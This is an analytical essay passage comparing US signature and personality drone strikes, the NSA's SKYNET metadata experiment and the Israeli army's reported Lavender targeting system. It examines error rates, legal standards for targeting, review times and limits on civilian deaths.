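The number of people wrongly marked depends on the length of the list as well as the error rate, so a better figure for the error rate would not settle it. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that greater accuracy does not mean restraint, since armies have used more precise weapons to justify more attacks. In Israel's earlier wars, when officers investigated each person, the list of people to be killed at home had a few dozen names, all senior commanders. With a 10% error rate, a list of 50 names would contain five mistakes.

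## How a match becomes a strike

The harm from a wrong match depends on what people do with it. In an American signature strike, analysts watched a group, judged that it behaved like militants and asked a superior for permission to fire. In the Israeli officers' accounts, Lavender supplied a name, an officer glanced at it and aircraft bombed the man's home. Nobody has documented a SKYNET match leading to a strike.

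### Signature strikes and Datta Khel

Until early 2008, American forces had to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader before attacking in Pakistan's tribal areas. President George W. Bush then relaxed the rule. According to a New York Times report quoted in Geographical Imaginations (2012), a geographer's blog about war, American forces could now attack a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

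In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Micah Zenko quotes a Bush official's summary of the test later that year: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." A CIA drone strike in Yemen in November 2002 was a personality strike aimed at Abu Ali al-Harithi, whose voice an NSA analyst had recognised on a phone call from the targeted car. It also killed the five men with him. Zenko traces signature strikes back to this attack because the CIA did not know who most of the men in the car were, but that stretches the term.

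Barack Obama learned of signature strikes in his first week as president, after a missile meant for a Taliban hideout killed a pro-government elder and four members of his family. According to Newsweek, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency did not always know who the men on the ground were, and Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." Michael Hayden, the CIA's director at the time, argued that attacking groups killed more militants and made the rest afraid to gather. Obama let the strikes continue but required the director, or the deputy in his absence, to approve each one. PBS dates the director's personal approval to August 2010. By either account, the director or deputy was approving each strike in Pakistan by 2011.

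The CIA has never published its signatures. A Los Angeles Times report quoted in Mother Jones (2010) describes "pattern of life" analysis based on drone cameras and other sources. According to a New York Times passage in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *President Obama’s Priestly Assassinations*, some State Department officials thought the criteria were too loose and joked that the CIA would take "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. In the same passage, sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers.

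On 17 March 2011, missiles from a drone hit a jirga, a meeting that settles local disputes, at Datta Khel in North Waziristan. The dispute was over a chromite mine. Forensic Architecture's *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013) describes the men sitting on the ground in two adjacent circles on the second day of the meeting. Pakistan's military commander in the area said the army had known about it for ten days, and members of a government police force were there, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths. Estimates of the death toll range from about 20 to 50. Pir Zubair Shah, a journalist from Waziristan, reports that the dead included four fighters, one of them a local commander, and 29 elders and tribesmen.

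American officials insisted that they had killed only militants. One told researchers that some of the men clearly had connections to al-Qaeda and that all of them "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to it. That reasoning treats behaviour as proof that the men were militants, so nothing learned about them later could count against it. A jirga with a few Taliban present may look much like a Taliban meeting from the air, so a phone call to the Pakistani army might have helped where a better camera would not.

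Journalists, not the CIA, called Datta Khel a signature strike, and the agency may have been following the commander. Airwars also cites reports that the US ambassador tried to stop the attack and that the CIA's director overruled him. If so, senior officials had time to object before the attack.

Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, asked which signatures could make such an attack lawful. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he explained that the behaviour must be enough to make someone a legitimate target, and the evidence must show that the person was really engaged in it. Of some 14 signatures, Heller singled out two as adequate: transporting weapons (merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are) and being in a known al-Qaeda compound in military use. He rejected three outright: being a man of military age in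 an area of terrorist activity, consorting with known militants, and travelling in a truck with other armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controls. Whether "facilitating" terrorism is enough depends on the help given. Guiding an armed group counts, but recruiting, financing or feeding fighters does not.

On this analysis, the presence of four fighters at a jirga could not make the other men lawful targets. Lavender would also have trouble meeting these tests. If sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant raised someone's rating, the program was counting consorting with militants against them. Civil defence work would not be a legally adequate reason to target someone, even if the program had identified their job correctly. Heller added that confirming membership of an armed group takes long surveillance, which low-ranking militants seldom receive. The Israeli army had the same problem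 with junior operatives, and reportedly used Lavender instead of carrying out that surveillance.

Heller's claim that the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes is less certain. In his abstract, in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), he notes that only 8% of 500 dead militants were senior enough for their identities to have been known beforehand. Reuters (2010) similarly found that the CIA had killed about 12 low-level fighters for every more senior one. But low-level fighters may also have died in strikes on commanders whom the CIA was targeting by name. Heller's better evidence is an American official's 2011 statement that signature strikes had killed twice as many wanted terrorists as personality strikes.

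### Phones, lists and SKYNET

Crider's claim in The Jordan Times that people launched strikes on software's recommendation came from her work on one case. On 29 August 2012, missiles in Khashamir, Yemen, killed an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda, a village policeman and three strangers who had come to see the imam. The dead men's relatives sued, alleging that the United States had targeted the strangers because of a suspicious pattern in metadata. In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America*, Judge Brown wrote that the appeals court had to accept the factual allegations as true at that stage. The court then dismissed the case because courts may not second-guess a decision to launch an attack, so the allegation remains untested. Even if it is true, an analyst could have found the pattern in phone records without a program recommending a strike.

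There is better evidence that the Americans used metadata to find people they had already named. The Intercept (2014) interviewed a former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the US military's manhunting force. He said the NSA located a listed suspect's SIM card using a device on the drone that imitated a phone tower and placed the handset to within 30 feet. By May 2013, he said, Obama had cleared 16 people in Yemen and five in Somalia for such strikes. NSA documents support his account of the tracking, but they do not describe a program that selected strangers to kill.

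Forces that tracked a phone could still kill people they had not identified. In September 2010, coalition aircraft in Takhar, Afghanistan, bombed a convoy that they believed was carrying a Taliban official. They killed a parliamentary candidate's election agent and nine campaign workers. Kate Clark, a researcher who investigated the strike, was told, "We were not tracking the names, we were targeting the telephones." Geographical Imaginations, which retells the case, also quotes the journalist Gareth Porter, who reported that someone whose phone had several links to numbers already on the military's kill-or-capture list was likely to be added to it. This is the closest reported American practice to Lavender, because phone data helped the military decide whom to target as well as where to find them. However, it relied on counting contacts, which SKYNET's courier experiment deliberately avoided.

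Martin Robbins argued that nothing in the leaked slides shows SKYNET's output feeding a kill list. The slides present the results as preliminary. Killing a courier would also end any chance of following him, and a courier eventually led to bin Laden. Robbins was right about the slides, but his argument doesn't rule out that the NSA passed on matches. Any record of that would be secret, and the agency may see no reason to spare a courier once it has finished following him.

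In 2016 Just Security judged that such data was probably one source among several, but concluded that when officials combine a doubtful match with other intelligence, the doubt remains and becomes harder to trace to any one decision. For example, JSOC required two sources for a strike, but the former operator said that both often relied on NSA data. If each source were wrong one time in ten (an invented figure), two independent sources would both be wrong one time in a hundred, but two that depended on the same SIM card could both be wrong one time in ten.

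### A known name and a doubtful status

Ackerman's comparison in Forever Wars does not clearly distinguish between not knowing who someone is and not knowing whether that person is a militant. There is also uncertainty about whether the person is at the place being attacked, which matters as much to the neighbours.

| Kind of strike | Name | Whether the person is a militant | Where the person is |
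|---|---|---|---|
| Signature strike | Unknown | Inferred from behaviour | Seen on camera |
| Personality strike | Known | Argued in a file that officials approve | Inferred from a phone, often with video |
| Strike on a Lavender target, in the officers' accounts | Known | Inferred from a rating | Inferred from automated tracking |

Ackerman's comparison holds only in that signature strikes and Lavender both infer militancy from a person's resemblance to militants. Having a name should make that inference safer, because an officer can look the man up and discover that he works for the civil defence service. Nobody watching a drone's video feed could look up the elders at Datta Khel, so skipping the check is harder to excuse in Gaza.

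A match can also lead the army to a man's home. In testimony recounted by Common Dreams, one officer said that by adding a man to Where's Daddy? he could put the home under constant drone surveillance and have it bombed when the man returned. Another, identified as A., said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because it was easier, according to Common Dreams. By contrast, an American official claimed that in Yemen in 2002 the US would not have fired on al-Harithi if the women in his party had been in the same car.

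### Twenty seconds or a target room

The US military's paperwork for killing a named target could be elaborate. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reproduces a request from October 2012 to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander in Afghanistan. The strike required signals intelligence pointing to him, a camera keeping him in view, and someone recognising him by sight no more than a day beforehand. Harm to bystanders also had to be unlikely. The officers rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. A drone killed a man the following week, but the military's summary still listed confirmation that he was Munib as pending. NATO then announced that ground forces had killed Munib in an operation several days after the drone strike.

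The officers who used Lavender did not describe any comparable file. One told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 18 years of full-time work at an hour each.

The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan give a different account, which Opinio Juris summarises. They call tools like Lavender "a very preliminary" part of targeting. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says they sometimes reject a recommendation and send it back.

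Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the Opinio Juris article, thinks both accounts may be true, because Mimran and Dahan describe how the process should work, while the officers describe what happened to it in the first weeks of the war. He points to the pace of the strikes, which the Israeli air force put at 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and from this Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any one time.

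That would give each target about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time, which is very little for a decision to bomb a house but about 50 times as long as 20 seconds. Many of the early targets were sites the army had known about for years, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a Lavender name. In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that armies don't need a lawyer to review every target, that urgent strikes get a shorter check, and that Elliott had trusted unnamed sources too readily. Elliott replied that few of the targets could have been urgent, because Israel had no ground troops in Gaza at the time.

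Even full vetting in the target room might not have caught men wrongly identified as militants. Lawyers and commanders can ask how many civilians live in a building and which bomb to use. But if the file identifies a man as a Hamas operative and nobody has rechecked the evidence, they have little reason to question it. Mimran and Dahan's account rebuts the officers' testimony only if someone in that room re-examined whether each man was a militant.

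### Permitted deaths and the 90% figure

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Common Dreams, found a similar limit of 20 per strike and a daily limit of 500 that the army lifted after a few days. Fortune reported that the military told The Guardian it follows the rules of proportionality.

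A limit on civilian deaths per strike does little to restrain a campaign with a long target list. If officers had attacked all 37,000 people and reached the limit each time, the rule would have permitted between 555,000 and 740,000 civilian deaths, or up to a third of Gaza's population. The actual death toll was far lower, but the daily limit could have capped the total, while the limit per strike could not.

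In May 2013, Obama said there must be "near-certainty" that a US strike would not kill or injure civilians. This sounds far stricter than Israeli practice as insiders describe it, but it was a president's public promise, not an account of US practice. A year earlier, administration officials had told the New York Times that they counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. This method makes it much easier to report few civilian deaths.

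Benjamin and Davies write that 90% of the people killed by American drones were not the intended targets. The figure comes from leaked documents about Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. In five months of 2012, 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, and the military counted 19 successes against its intended targets. It is unclear from the documents whether the 155 include those 19, so the share of the dead who were not targets is either 88% or 89%. Over 14 months, the campaign killed 219 people, including at least 35 targets, which lowers the share to about 84%.

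The figure is sound for those five months but is weak evidence about signature strikes, because every Haymaker mission targeted a named individual. It also doesn't mean that 90% of the dead were civilians. The leaker said they were not all innocent, according to Fortune (2015). The military labelled the dead as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise, so its records can't be used to determine how many actually were enemies. Haymaker's airstrikes killed about six people each, fewer than the Israeli army reportedly allowed for one junior operative, though this compares actual deaths with a permitted maximum. During the same five months, 27 ground raids captured 61 people and killed two.

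### Scale

Estimates of how many people American drones killed in Pakistan between 2004 and early 2016 range from about 2,500 to 4,000. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people within weeks. Comparing these figures is misleading because Lavender's counts people marked, not killed, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

A fairer comparison for Lavender's list is the American-led coalition's kill-or-capture list for Afghanistan. In September 2010, after nine years of war, that list contained 744 people, according to a document that The Intercept obtained. Lavender's was about 50 times as long, for a territory with less than a tenth of Afghanistan's population. Even the American list already extended well beyond senior leaders. In Kunar province, more than 80% of the targets had the second-lowest of four priority ratings.

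### The rule on doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. In its 2016 Law of War Manual, the US Defense Department denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty, contained any such presumption. Commanders had only to decide in good faith on the information available. In July 2023 the department revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. The revision came long after Datta Khel and the SKYNET experiment and just before Lavender, but the manual does not bind Israel.

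None of these texts specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications" to justify one, given the circumstances. However strict the standard is, it applies to each person separately. An average accuracy of 90% therefore cannot justify attacking a man whose rating only just passed the threshold, and checking that he is male does not reduce the doubt about whether he is a fighter. Ratings do make weak cases easier to find than a drone crew's impressions do, so an army could use them to decide whom to investigate further before attacking. The officers say their army lowered the threshold when it ran short of targets.
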